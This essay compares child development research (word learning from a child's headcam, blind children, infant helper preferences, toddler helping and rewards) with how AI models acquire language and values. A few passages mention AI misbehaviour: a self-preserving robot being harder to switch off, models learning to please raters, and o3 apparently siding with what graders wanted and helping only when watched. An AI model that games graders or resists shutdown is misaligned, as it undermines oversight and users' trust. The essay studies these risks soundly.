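In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much a network could learn about words from what one boy saw and heard. He wore a camera on his head for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of the recordings, about 1% of the time he was awake. This gave them 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, which contained about 225,000 words in total.

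One part of the network turned a frame into a list of numbers, and another part did the same for an utterance. Training made the two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance had occurred together, and less alike if they hadn't. For each frame, it reduced the quantity

L = −log [ exp(s₀/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ]

Here s₀ is the similarity between the frame and its own utterance, and the sum covers that utterance and all the others in the batch. The constant τ, which was 0.07 in a later version, controls how much small differences in similarity affect the probability. With that value, if a frame has a similarity of 0.5 with its own utterance and 0.3 with the only other one in the batch, the network gives its own utterance a probability of about 95%. The training data had no labels showing which object an utterance referred to, or whether it referred to any.

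The researchers then gave the network a word, such as "ball" or "crib", and four frames from the boy's recordings. Across 22 words, it picked the right frame 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored 66.7%. A network trained on shuffled data, in which utterances no longer matched what the boy was seeing, scored 26.7%.

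The gap between the network and CLIP was small partly because the test used frames from a baby's camera, which are often cluttered and hard to label. On photographs of 64 kinds of objects against a white background, the network scored 34.7% and CLIP scored 99.4%. The network had mostly learned what things looked like in one child's surroundings. It also mixed up "hand" and "sand", because adults mainly talked about the boy's hands while he was playing in sand.

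The psychologist Michael Tomasello thought the network might learn words roughly as a dog or a parrot does. He asked how it could learn that a doll is also a "toy", or what "this" and "it" mean (comments to the *Washington Post*, reproduced in Language Hat's *AI + Language Learning = Whee!*). Vong and colleagues tested only words for things a camera can see, so their results don't answer his questions.

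The earlier result might also have depended on which boy was recorded. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, used software to transcribe about 500 hours of recordings from three children, including the original boy. They trained separate networks on each child's recordings and tested them on 41 words, using frames from videos the networks hadn't seen. The best scores for the three children were 51%, 49% and 43%. The networks did worse on frames from another child's videos and scored only 28% to 37% on photographs with a white background.

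The lowest score came from a girl whose parents often discussed things that weren't in view. Vong and Lake suggest that the differences in score depend on how many frames closely match what someone was saying. The boy's recordings had 9,320 such frames, and the other two children's had 3,514 and 3,223. The scores follow the same order, but the boy had nearly three times as many frames as the second child and scored only 2 points higher, while the second child had 9% more than the girl and scored 6 points higher. Three children are too few to settle whether this explanation is right, but they do show that the original finding wasn't a fluke.

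### Adding pictures to text

If seeing were essential to learning language, pictures should help a small model a good deal. The BabyLM competitions, which train models on child-sized amounts of text, have tested this with a category for models that also use images. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry in that category beat the organizers' own models. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the category's only entry that year averaged 19.9 on the language-only tests, compared with 29.9 and 31.1 for the organizers' two models with images and 43.5 for their best text-only model.

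These results probably reflect the competition's setup as much as the value of sight. Half the words in the organizers' dataset for the image category came from captions, which are poor material for learning how people talk. The images also came already processed, which may have limited what a model could learn from them.

Other studies suggest that pictures help with some parts of language but not others. *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling* (2024) describes a method that links individual words to images. The method made small models better at judging which words are related and at predicting the features of things, regardless of the amount of training data, whereas an earlier method helped mainly when data was scarce. However, models trained with images tend to do worse on grammar than models trained only on text, as *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only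 Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* confirms.

### What blind children learn about color

Blind children are a better test of whether words depend on sight, because they learn language from their families as other children do. *The role of vision in the acquisition of words* (Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson, 2024) compared parents' reports on 40 children born blind and 6,574 sighted children. On average, the blind children's vocabulary was about half a year behind.

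Some of this delay may have a social cause. *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children* points out that sight helps a child and an adult attend to the same thing, which makes it easier for the child to work out what the adult is naming. A blind child can't see where the adult is looking, in addition to missing visual properties such as an object's color.

Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, compared 36 blind children with 72 sighted children who knew the same number of words. The blind children said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see", but still said some. Campbell and her colleagues review research showing that blind adults judge the similarity of words like "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost exactly as sighted adults do. Blind adults also associate blue with cold and red with hot, and the contexts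 in which people use color words predict these associations in both groups.

People don't learn everything from talk, though. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. Perhaps people rarely mention the size of a bear because they assume everyone has seen one.

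This is strong evidence against the idea that each word needs its own sensory experience. But a blind child can still touch, hear and taste things, and she can use the words she learns that way to understand other words. A model trained only on text has no words learned through the senses. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared this to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese.

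Yet text-only models learn some of what the dictionary seems to leave out. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that such models represent color words in a pattern that partly matches how people perceive the colors. A model may represent red as closer to orange than to green even if it captures nothing of what seeing red is like. Words like "promise" and "unfair" describe much less that can be seen, so a model's lack of vision is a weak reason to think it can't understand them.

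### Acting and getting a response

Vong and colleagues acknowledge that their network benefited from the boy's actions and attention, and from his interactions with other people. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* explains that infants constantly move to change what they can see. When they hear an object's name during play, they tend to look at one object rather than at everything in view. The boy's choices shaped the footage the network learned from, but the network made no such choices itself.

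A 1963 experiment suggests that controlling one's own movement can matter for learning. Richard Held and Alan Hein kept pairs of kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day, when one kitten walked around a small carousel and pulled the other along in a basket. Both saw much the same things. The kittens that walked learned to put out their paws as a surface came near and to avoid an apparent drop. The kittens that rode did not, but they caught up after about two days of moving freely.

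The kittens were learning to guide their movements by sight, which they could hardly practice without moving. Language seems to depend less on movement. Some children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles, never crawl or walk, but they generally learn to talk at about the usual age.

There is better evidence that other people matter. In 2003, Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu studied 32 American babies at nine months, an age when babies are getting worse at hearing differences between many foreign sounds. Half came to twelve 25-minute sessions in which Mandarin speakers read to them and played with them, and the other half had similar sessions in English. The researchers then tested whether the babies could tell apart two Mandarin consonants that English doesn't distinguish. The babies who had heard Mandarin were right about 66% of the time and the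 others about 57%. After five hours, the Mandarin group did about as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives.

In a second experiment, another 32 babies heard the same speakers and material in recordings, half with video and half with sound alone. Neither group did better than the babies who had heard only English.

The contrast is striking, but each group had only 16 babies, and the live speakers held their attention better than the recordings did. Babies can also do some statistical learning without social contact, since eight-month-olds can pick out invented words from a synthetic voice after two minutes of listening. The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that babies learn some things about speech much more easily from a person who is paying attention to them.

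Young children may be able to learn words from a person who isn't in the room. In 2014, Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff taught new verbs to children aged about two to two and a half. The children learned from an adult on a live video call about as well as from one who was present. They didn't learn from a recording of the adult's call with another child, in which her smiles and questions came at the wrong moments for the child watching. If children learn because the adult responds to them, a system without a body could in principle take part in the same kind of exchange.

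### Human feedback as a kind of conversation

Pretraining is more like the recordings, because the text stays the same whatever the model does. In *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025) argue that training on human feedback partly restores the missing interaction. Adults nod when they understand a child and ask what she means when they don't. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues suggest that people's ratings similarly bring a model's language closer to what its users expect.

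Their evidence comes from a common mistake. After "The dog with the cats", the correct verb is "is", but people often say "are" because of the nearby plural. The researchers gave nine kinds of sentences to two OpenAI models, an early GPT-3 called davinci and a later version, text-davinci-003, that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. Across the nine kinds, the correlation between the model's accuracy and people's was −0.04 for davinci and 0.86 for the later model. On sentences like the one about the dog, accuracy fell from 97% to 28%, seemingly because of the feedback.

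This result rests on two models and nine data points, so the true correlation for the later model could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.97. The models also differed in more than feedback. OpenAI's documentation described text-davinci-003 as a descendant of a different base model that had also been trained on computer code. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues call their results preliminary and say only that feedback was "seemingly" the main difference. They also think people's mistakes with "is" and "are" probably don't come from feedback, so the model may have come to resemble people for an unrelated reason.

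Training on feedback resembles conversation in one important respect, because the model produces its own answers and they have consequences, which never happens in pretraining. But a toddler who says "juice" and gets a spoon can point, shout or try another word, and she finds out at once whether it worked. In feedback training, a rater usually compares finished answers, and a reward model then replaces the rater. The rating also measures whether someone liked an answer, while a child learns from a parent's puzzled look that she wasn't understood. A model that learns mainly from ratings might learn to please people more than to communicate with them.

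In 2025, the BabyLM organizers tested a simpler kind of interaction by letting small "student" models learn from larger "teacher" models. In the winning entry, the student finished a story and the teacher scored it for coherence, readability and creativity. Charpentier and colleagues report that this model averaged 37.6 and the best text-only model averaged 43.5. In a fairer comparison, between two of the organizers' own models that shared the GPT-2 design, the one that learned from a teacher's corrections averaged 37.3 and the one trained only on text averaged 36.2. The corrected model did slightly better on tests of how closely models resemble people and slightly worse on ordinary language tasks.

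*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes models that learned from dialogue and then from several kinds of feedback inspired by child development. The best one scored 56% on BLiMP, the test of ordinary grammar, while the organizers' model scored 72%. The dialogue-trained models did improve at tracking the contents of a set of boxes. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) ended the separate categories for images and interaction for 2026, partly because few people had entered them.

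In all these cases, a program supplied the feedback, and the student model had no message of its own to communicate. The results show that such feedback doesn't make a small model learn language as efficiently as a child, but they are weak evidence about what a child gains from a parent who is trying to understand her.

### Whether caring starts with bodily needs

A toddler who wants juice keeps trying to make herself understood. The neurologist Antonio Damasio has argued since the 1990s that wanting and caring grow out of the body's efforts to stay alive. An animal has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and much else within narrow limits. Hunger, pain and comfort reflect how well it is doing this, so some things are good for the animal and others bad before it has learned anything. In Damasio's view, social feelings such as shame and sympathy build on the same system. Memories of past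 feelings also steer decisions, because considering a plan like one that ended badly brings back some of the bad feeling.

Damasio's best-known patient, whom he called Elliot, closely resembles the man in Sutskever's story who lost his emotions. After a tumor damaged the front of his brain, Elliot could still explain how people should handle awkward social situations, but his own bad decisions ruined his working life. Damasio's group later described two adults who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. They grew up lying and stealing with no apparent remorse, and, unlike Elliot, they also did badly on tests of moral reasoning.

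These cases suggest that emotion helps people act on what they know, and perhaps helps children acquire values. However, there are only two early cases, and all three patients had damaged brains and intact bodies. If signals from the body were essential, losing them should also lead to bad decisions. Patients like Elliot tend to do poorly at a gambling game that rewards avoiding risky decks of cards. But people with spinal cord injuries have done no worse at it than others, and neither have people with pure autonomic failure, which disrupts bodily reactions such as a racing heart.

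Damasio can reply that the brain is able to simulate a bodily reaction without producing one. This is reasonable, but it makes a body seem less necessary for AI, since a computer might run such a simulation too.

A formula that Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed in 2014 shows how little of this depends on flesh:

r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

H is the state of the body, D is its distance from where it should be, and the reward r is how much closer an action brings it. If blood sugar is 3 units too low and a snack raises it by 2, the reward is 2. If blood sugar was already right, the same snack gives a reward of −2. A programmer could use this formula for a robot's battery, or for a number that measures nothing. A learner trained on this reward would tend to keep the number where it should be, but the formula doesn't settle whether the system would feel anything. Byrnes's proposal to give AI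 innate drives relies on something similar.

In 2019, Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials so that the robots would have something to lose. This could give a robot a reason to look after itself, but wouldn't make it look after anyone else. Crocodiles, for example, have bodily needs but show little sign of sympathy for their prey. Man and Damasio also wanted their robots to feel empathy, which is a separate requirement. Without empathy, a robot with a strong drive to avoid damage might also be harder to switch off.

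### People who feel no pain

A narrower version of Damasio's idea is that people may care about each other's pain because they have felt pain themselves. This is easier to test because a few people are born unable to feel pain. As children, they often burn themselves or break bones without noticing.

In 2006, Nicolas Danziger, Kenneth Prkachin and Jean-Claude Willer studied twelve people with congenital insensitivity to pain. They rated the pain of situations described to them much as other people did, and were about as good at recognizing pain in faces. But when they watched videos of injuries that didn't show how the victim reacted, they on average judged the injuries less painful and found them less upsetting than other people did, though their responses varied a good deal. Those who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire tended to judge other people's pain as greater. The researchers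 found no such link in the comparison group.

Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron followed this up in 2009 with brain scans of people with the same condition. The anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which usually respond to the sight of someone else in pain, responded in these people too. Researchers had often taken activity there as a sign that people understand another's pain by reliving their own. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who have never felt pain have none to relive.

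Studies of blind people have found a similar pattern. People can learn a great deal about an experience they have never had, but they may misjudge cases where others use that experience to infer what nobody has said. If this carries over to models, a model might overlook suffering that nobody mentions, even if it responds well when someone describes it. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by giving models accounts of injuries with and without the victim's reactions.

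The studies involved very few people, and rating someone's pain isn't the same as helping them. The participants had felt hunger, fear and grief, and as children they had presumably wanted comfort from their parents. Their concern for others could have grown from any of these experiences. The studies are evidence against the idea that people must feel a particular kind of suffering before they can care about it, but they don't show that someone who had never felt anything could care.

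### What models without bodies can tell us

Language models have weakened the claim about meaning more than the others. Models trained only on text mostly make sense when they describe the physical world, though it was once reasonable to expect nonsense from a system with no senses. They may still lack something that seeing and touching provide. But even if a model understood words completely, that would tell us little about its values, since a con artist can understand "honest" as well as anyone and still deceive people.

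Models also show that a learner can become fluent without anyone responding to it, but they need far more language than a child does. Conversation may be a large part of why children need so little. For learning values, it also matters who responds. A boy who bites his friend sees the friend cry, while a model in training usually gets feedback only from its grader.

The claim that caring needs a body is the only one of the three that is directly about values. A model's fluency is not evidence for or against it, because a system could describe concern perfectly without having any. If caring means having certain feelings, none of these experiments can show whether a model could care. But a lasting tendency to choose or refuse certain things doesn't obviously require feelings, since the small network that sought cheese in mazes had such a tendency without feeling hunger.

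If a model kept refusing to hurt people even when hurting them would raise its score, that would be evidence that values in this sense don't need a body. If it stopped refusing as soon as refusing lowered its score, that would fit the claim that values need a body. But it would fit Byrnes's view equally well, since he would say that the model had the knowledge a body would provide but the wrong rewards.

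## Where children's values come from

Arguments about what AI models will value usually rely on an account of how children acquire values. Shard theorists think a child's values form from crude rewards and experience, while Byrnes gives more credit to innate drives and Millidge gives more to language. None of them ran experiments on children, but psychologists have run many, and for about twenty years they have argued over whether babies prefer kind behavior before anyone could have taught them to.

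Part of the argument is about the word "innate". The philosopher Paul Griffiths complained that it combines three ideas: that a trait develops similarly in many environments, that every member of the species has it, and that natural selection produced it. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, uses it to mean "unlearned". An unlearned preference can still change. For example, people dislike bitter tastes from birth but can come to enjoy them. Carruthers also notes that some unlearned traits appear late, as the body matures. So the age at which a moral preference appears, whether six months or three years, doesn't establish whether it was learned.

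### Babies who reached for the helper

Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published the best-known experiment in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). Babies watched a wooden shape with large eyes try and fail to climb a hill. Sometimes a second shape pushed the climber up from below, and sometimes a third shape pushed it back down. After a baby had seen this many times, an experimenter held out the helper and the hinderer to see which one the baby would reach for. Fourteen of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper.

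The babies showed no such preference when the researchers replaced the climber with an object that had no eyes and never moved by itself. Other babies chose between a neutral character and either the helper or the hinderer. At both ages, seven of eight preferred the helper to the neutral character, and seven of eight preferred the neutral character to the hinderer. This suggests that the babies both liked the helper and disliked the hinderer. Reaching for something is also better evidence of a preference than looking at it.

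In *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers*, Hamlin argued that such findings support the idea of an innate moral core, which would stay largely intact throughout life and limit the effects of later experience. If she is right, parents teach kindness to a child who already favors it, and a model without that preference might learn something different from the same lessons.

But preferring helpful people doesn't make someone helpful. A completely selfish person would also rather deal with someone who helps than someone who gets in the way. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom describe the ability to distinguish the two as a way to tell friend from foe, which is useful to any social animal. Even if every baby chose the helper, this would show a value about whom to approach, and only perhaps the beginnings of one about how to treat others.

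In 2012, Damian Scarf and his colleagues suggested a simpler explanation. In the original show, the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, and they found that babies chose whichever character appeared with the bouncing. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes in Scarf's version didn't point up the hill, so the babies may not have realized that it was trying to reach the top.

### The ManyBabies test

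Later attempts to repeat the result often failed. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, failed twice to replicate a related puppet show in which 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used the hill scenario, with detailed advice from Hamlin. Sixteen of their 32 infants reached for the helper, the number expected by chance.

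The ManyBabies collaboration then ran a much larger test, ManyBabies 4, which Kelsey Lucca and colleagues, including Hamlin, reported in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, and the analysis included 567 of them. Of the infants who saw a climber with a goal, 49.34% chose the helper. Of those who saw an object without a goal, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. These figures didn't differ reliably from 50% or from each other.

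Lucca and colleagues concluded that the preference in the hill experiment is weaker than people had thought, develops later, or doesn't exist. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) point out in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that every laboratory used the same method, which could explain the null result, and that the pandemic may have had some effect. Lucca and colleagues also left 451 babies out of their analysis, which is a lot, although babies often get upset or won't choose.

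### What the null result leaves standing

The wider literature seems more favorable to Hamlin. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis prompted partly by the ManyBabies failure, combined 181 results from 4,036 infants up to 32 months old. It estimated that 64% of infants preferred characters who helped, comforted or shared fairly over characters who did the opposite (95% confidence interval 61% to 68%). Results differed between live shows and films, which could matter here because the ManyBabies laboratories used films.

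There are two reasons to be cautious about the 64% figure. First, larger studies found smaller effects, as we would expect if small studies with disappointing results tended to go unpublished, although the meta-analysis found no sign of publication bias. Second, a 64% preference can't easily explain the original result. If each baby had a 64% chance of choosing the helper, at least 26 of 28 would choose it in only about one in 2,000 repeats of the experiment. Either the 2007 procedure worked unusually well, or something other than helping influenced the babies.

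Hamlin's group has continued to find the preference in other settings. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) tested 141 infants over video calls. A puppet lost its ball, and another puppet either gave it back or took it away. The infants looked more at a puppet that always helped than at one that always hindered. But when a puppet acted out of character in just one of five shows, they no longer reliably preferred the more helpful one, and when that act came first, they showed no preference at all. Parents and siblings are rarely so consistent. If infants can judge only characters who never vary, this ability probably can't do much to guide their early moral learning.

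In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (2025), Geraci, Surian and colleagues showed five-day-olds two films side by side. In one, a ball helped another by pushing it up a slope, and in the other, a ball hindered another by pushing it down. Fourteen of 18 babies looked longer at the helping film, with average looking times of 45.6 seconds for helping and 30.1 seconds for hindering. When the pushed ball never moved by itself, only six of 18 looked longer at the upward push. The researchers repeated the first comparison with 18 more babies, and 14 of them looked longer at the helping film. They couldn't repeat the second because the lead author was moving to another university and lost access to newborns.

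Five days is very little time to learn what helping is, so if the finding holds up, some of this sensitivity is probably unlearned. But the samples are small and come from one team, and newborns who look longer at something don't necessarily approve of it. Geraci and colleagues say it is still unclear whether infants' earliest responses are moral or only social. A baby might just prefer to watch two things move toward the same goal.

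The null result in ManyBabies 4 means that the hill experiment doesn't prove six-month-olds prefer good behavior. That result also isn't evidence that children learn their morals from scratch, since a preference could be weak at seven months and develop later without being taught.

### Toddlers who help without being asked

How toddlers behave is better evidence of their values than which puppet they reach for. *When revealed after the fact, selfish intentions undermine prosocial actions in 5-year-olds* (2026) acknowledges that infants' prosocial preference may be weaker or emerge later than researchers first thought, but notes that toddlers' own behavior shows a strong one.

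In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested whether 24 children aged 18 months would help a man they barely knew with ten different problems. For example, he dropped a clothespin while hanging up laundry and couldn't reach it, or walked into the doors of a cabinet with his arms full of magazines. In matching control scenes he didn't need help, because he had thrown the clothespin down on purpose. Twenty-two of the children helped at least once, and they picked up the clothespin much more often when he seemed to want it. He never thanked or rewarded them, and most of the help came within ten seconds, before he had looked at the child or mentioned the problem.

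The children had to work out what the man wanted and care enough to cross the room, so this is much closer to a value. It still doesn't show that the tendency is unlearned, because by 18 months a child has spent hundreds of days with people who hand her things and praise her when she hands something back.

*Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* argues that helping grows out of such exchanges, and cites evidence linking it to caregivers' encouragement and praise early in the second year. In 2017, Audun Dahl and colleagues tested this link with 69 infants aged 13 to 18 months, encouraging and praising half of them for helping. Among those younger than 15 months, the praised infants helped twice as often as the others, and they continued to help more on several later occasions without encouragement. The older infants helped about as much either way.

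This pattern fits a view between the two extremes. Something makes a one-year-old want to join in with what adults are doing and enjoy their delight when she does. Praise then leads her to start helping sooner, and after a few months she helps without it. Pope and Turner could accept this account, as could Byrnes, because they disagree mainly about how much a child's initial drives determine.

### Rewarding a child for helping

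In 2008, Warneken and Tomasello gave 36 children aged 20 months several chances to help an adult. Each time a child in one group helped, she got a small cube as a reward, which she could drop into a toy to make it jingle. A second group got praise, and a third got no response. Then the rewards and praise stopped, and the children had more chances to help.

Children who had received nothing went on to help 89% of the time, compared with 81% for those who had received praise and only 53% for those who had received cubes.

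With about a dozen children in each group, the exact percentages could easily be off. The children who had received cubes may also have been disappointed, since only they had lost something they liked. But an older experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised a certificate for drawing to some preschoolers who already enjoyed it. One to two weeks later, with no certificates on offer, these children spent 8.6% of their free time drawing. Children who had never been offered a certificate spent 16.7%, and those who had received one as a surprise after drawing spent 18.1%. So rewards put children off drawing only when they had drawn in order to get them.

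Psychologists usually explain such results by saying that the reward changes what the child thinks she is doing. A girl who at first picks up a clothespin because the man wants it starts picking it up to get the cube as a reward, and stops when there are no more cubes.

If rewards affected children as they do learners in simple reinforcement learning, a child who had earned five cubes by helping would be more inclined to help than a child who had earned none. Her habit might fade once the cubes stopped, but she shouldn't end up helping less than a child who was never rewarded. The surprise certificates don't fit this simple account either, because in it a reward reinforces the behavior that earned it whether or not the learner expected it. To explain both experiments, we have to suppose that the children already had a reason to help or draw, and that a promised reward can replace it.

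The comparison "we reward the model for being helpful, just as parents reward their children" is based on a poor description of children. Parents mostly don't give toddlers material rewards for being kind, and those who did might get less kindness. Praise from someone the child already wants to please does seem to work.

It's less clear whether reward can do the same damage to a model. A company usually stops training a model before releasing it, so the model can't then learn to help less because the rewards have stopped. But it could have learned to help only when a grader seems to be checking. Tests of OpenAI's o3, in which later versions sided more with whatever they believed the grader wanted, suggest this is possible. To match the 2008 experiment more closely, researchers could start with a model that already helped people because it had learned to imitate helpful text. They would reward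 one copy for helping and leave another alone, then give both copies a task that the copies had good reason to think nobody was scoring. If the rewarded copy helped less, the comparison with children would be closer and more worrying than it now looks.

### Moral rules that nobody seems to teach

Older children have moral views that go well beyond helping. Some philosophers, chiefly John Mikhail and Susan Dwyer, argue that children arrive at moral rules more complicated than the ones adults teach them, so part of moral knowledge must be inborn. Their argument is modeled on Chomsky's argument about grammar.

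Mikhail relies on cases like the trolley problem. In a large online survey that he published with Marc Hauser and others in 2007, 85% of people thought it permissible to turn a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one person instead of five. Only 12% thought it permissible to push a man into its path, although this would also kill one and save five. Most couldn't give a good reason for the difference. Mikhail argues that people unconsciously apply a stricter rule against harming someone as a means to an end than against harming someone as a side effect. He reports similar answers from children between eight and twelve. Many parents couldn't explain this distinction, and few have ever explained it to a child.

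Dwyer starts from the observation that, by about three or four, children treat hitting differently from wearing pajamas to school. They say that wearing pajamas would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but hitting would still be wrong. Yet adults often respond to both by saying "don't do that".

However, children have more evidence than this suggests. A child who gets hit usually cries, while wearing pajamas doesn't make anyone cry. Judith Smetana watched toddlers with their mothers and in daycare, and found that people also responded differently. They tended to mention the pain when they objected to hitting, but more often just gave orders when they objected to breaking a convention. The trolley cases are harder to explain this way, but children of eight to twelve have heard many excuses like "I didn't mean to".

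The argument also concerns only what children know, so even if it succeeded, it would leave open why people act on that knowledge.

### How the pattern of examples can teach a rule

Shaun Nichols and his colleagues have given the most detailed reply. They take a distinction that seems too subtle to teach and show how a learner could pick it up from the examples she does and doesn't get.

Most people think it's worse to cause harm than to let it happen. Nichols asked how a child could learn that a rule forbids causing an outcome but not allowing it. Suppose a family has a rule about toys on the stairs. The rule might forbid only putting toys there, or it might also forbid leaving a toy there if you notice one. A child scolded for putting a toy on the stairs has broken both versions, so the child can't tell from any single scolding which one is the rule.

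The size principle can explain how a child learns that a rule forbids putting a toy on the stairs but not ignoring one that is already there, because it favors the rule that covers fewer cases. If there are 10 ways to put a toy on the stairs and 10 ways to ignore one, the narrow rule covers 10 cases and a broad rule against both covers 20. Each scolding for putting a toy there is twice as likely under the narrow rule, so five of them favor it by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. Nobody has to tell the child that ignoring a toy is allowed. In recordings of adults talking to young children, Nichols and his colleagues found that nearly all the corrections were about something the child had done.

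In an experiment published in 2016, adults had to work out an unfamiliar rule from examples of people breaking it. Some saw only examples of a person causing a forbidden result, such as putting an object where it shouldn't be. Others saw examples that included a person who found the object there and left it. Everyone then judged whether the rule covered a new case in which somebody merely let the result stand. The first group mostly thought it didn't, while the second group was much more likely to think it did.

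So people can learn the distinction between doing and allowing from examples, without being told that it exists. But one result fits the size principle less well. People inferred the narrow rule from a single example of an act, although under the principle one example should favor that rule by only about 2 to 1. People seem to expect rules to be about acts before they see any evidence, and a defender of Mikhail could say that this expectation is the inborn part.

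People tend to expect a new rule to forbid doing something but not letting it happen, and they might have learned this from a childhood full of rules about acts. Alisabeth Ayars and Shaun Nichols tested that possibility in 2017. They taught people three made-up rules that forbade letting something happen, then gave them a new rule to work out. These people were more likely than others to think the new rule also forbade letting something happen. A few minutes of practice could therefore shift the expectation, which suggests that people might have learned it in the first place.

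These experiments show that adults can learn this way, but not that three-year-olds do. The adults had decades of experience with many kinds of rules. The explanation also assumes that parents' corrections are a fair sample of what the rule forbids. If parents scold children for what they happen to see, and rarely notice a child walking past a toy, the lack of scoldings for walking past is weak evidence about the rule. Infants similarly drew weaker conclusions from balls that seemed to come out of a box by chance.

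The distinction between doing harm and allowing it is easier for a language model to learn than for a child, because the model's training text includes explicit discussions of it, many of them by philosophers. So if a model draws the distinction well, that is no evidence that a child could learn it from scoldings.

In his 2004 book *Sentimental Rules*, Nichols argued that we take rules against hurting people especially seriously because suffering already upsets us. On that account, a child learns the content of the rule from examples but already has much of the motive to follow it. This fits the evidence on toddlers, who were willing to help before they could have understood an explanation of why they should.

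### Values that run in families

In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that shard theory treats the newborn mind as too close to a blank slate, with little more than a few simple rewards. He said twin and adoption studies show that genes influence nearly every value anyone has measured. He put the heritability of political values at about 40% and listed religiosity, vegetarianism, attitudes to dishonesty and sensitivity to injustice as other heritable values. A 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, found an average heritability of 49% and typically little effect from growing up in the same home.

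To see what such figures mean, it helps to know where they come from. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, then

h² = 2(r₁ − r₂)

Here h² is the heritability, r₁ is the correlation between identical twins' scores, and r₂ is the same correlation for fraternal twins. Suppose a questionnaire about honesty gives correlations of 0.5 and 0.3. The heritability is then 0.4, so genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in scores. The shared home accounts for r₁ − h², or 10%, and everything else, including measurement error, accounts for the remaining 50%.

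Heritability therefore describes differences between people in a particular population, not how much of a trait is built in. Genes give nearly everyone ten fingers, and most people with fewer lost them in accidents, so the heritability of finger number is low. Similarly, if every baby were born with an equally strong dislike of hearing others cry, that dislike could be the basis of all human kindness and still add nothing to the heritability of kindness.

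A value can also be heritable without being built in. Some people are born more easily disgusted, or more easily upset by an animal's pain, and are more likely to stop eating meat when they learn where it comes from. Their genes make vegetarianism more likely by changing what they find unpleasant, without encoding the idea itself.

Miller knew that heritability concerns differences between people and doesn't explain how a trait develops, but he still thought the evidence contradicted shard theory's assumption that the brain learns most of its circuits from scratch. One reader replied that the evidence doesn't contradict the theory, because the theory is about how a value develops. Babies are born with a blink reflex but not with an abstract fear of death, so if that fear is heritable, genes must influence it through learning. Turner agreed that evolution can favor genes that tend to make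 people care more about their own group, for example, but he denied that genes can specify a circuit that fires only when someone is thinking about death.

Miller answered that the route from genes to a finger is also too complicated for anyone to follow, but genes still build fingers. This is a fair warning against ruling something out because we can't imagine how it works, but fingers don't depend on concepts that a child picks up from stories and conversation. Turner's side has the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether values can be both learned and heritable. Inherited differences in how rewarding people find a smile, or how quickly they learn from punishment, would be enough to make learned values heritable.

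But the evidence does count against shard theory's broader claim that how a learner is built matters relatively little. Brothers who grow up in the same home get many of the same lessons, yet their values still differ, partly because of fairly small genetic differences. A person and a neural network differ in far more ways than two brothers do, so it would be odd to assume that those differences hardly matter.

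Parents may have more influence than the small effect of the home in these studies suggests, because most of the families taught roughly the same basic lessons about lying and hitting, and an influence that everyone shares can't explain why people differ. The effect of the home also depends on the value and on age. In a 2005 study by Laura Koenig and colleagues, adult male twins described how religious they were and how religious they had been as children. The shared home accounted for 56% of the differences in childhood but only 18% in adulthood, while heritability rose from 12% to 44%. Which religion a person belongs to, as opposed to how devout they are, depends mostly on their family. Parents seem to have a good deal of influence over what their children are taught to value, but less over how much it matters to them as adults.

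### What anyone can assume about children

By the middle of their second year, children are probably willing to help others and respond to other people's pleasure and distress. Nobody has shown how much of this is unlearned. The evidence from younger babies is too weak to show that they start with moral preferences. No experiment has shown that exposure alone produces concern for others, because every child in these studies already had drives and a caregiver.

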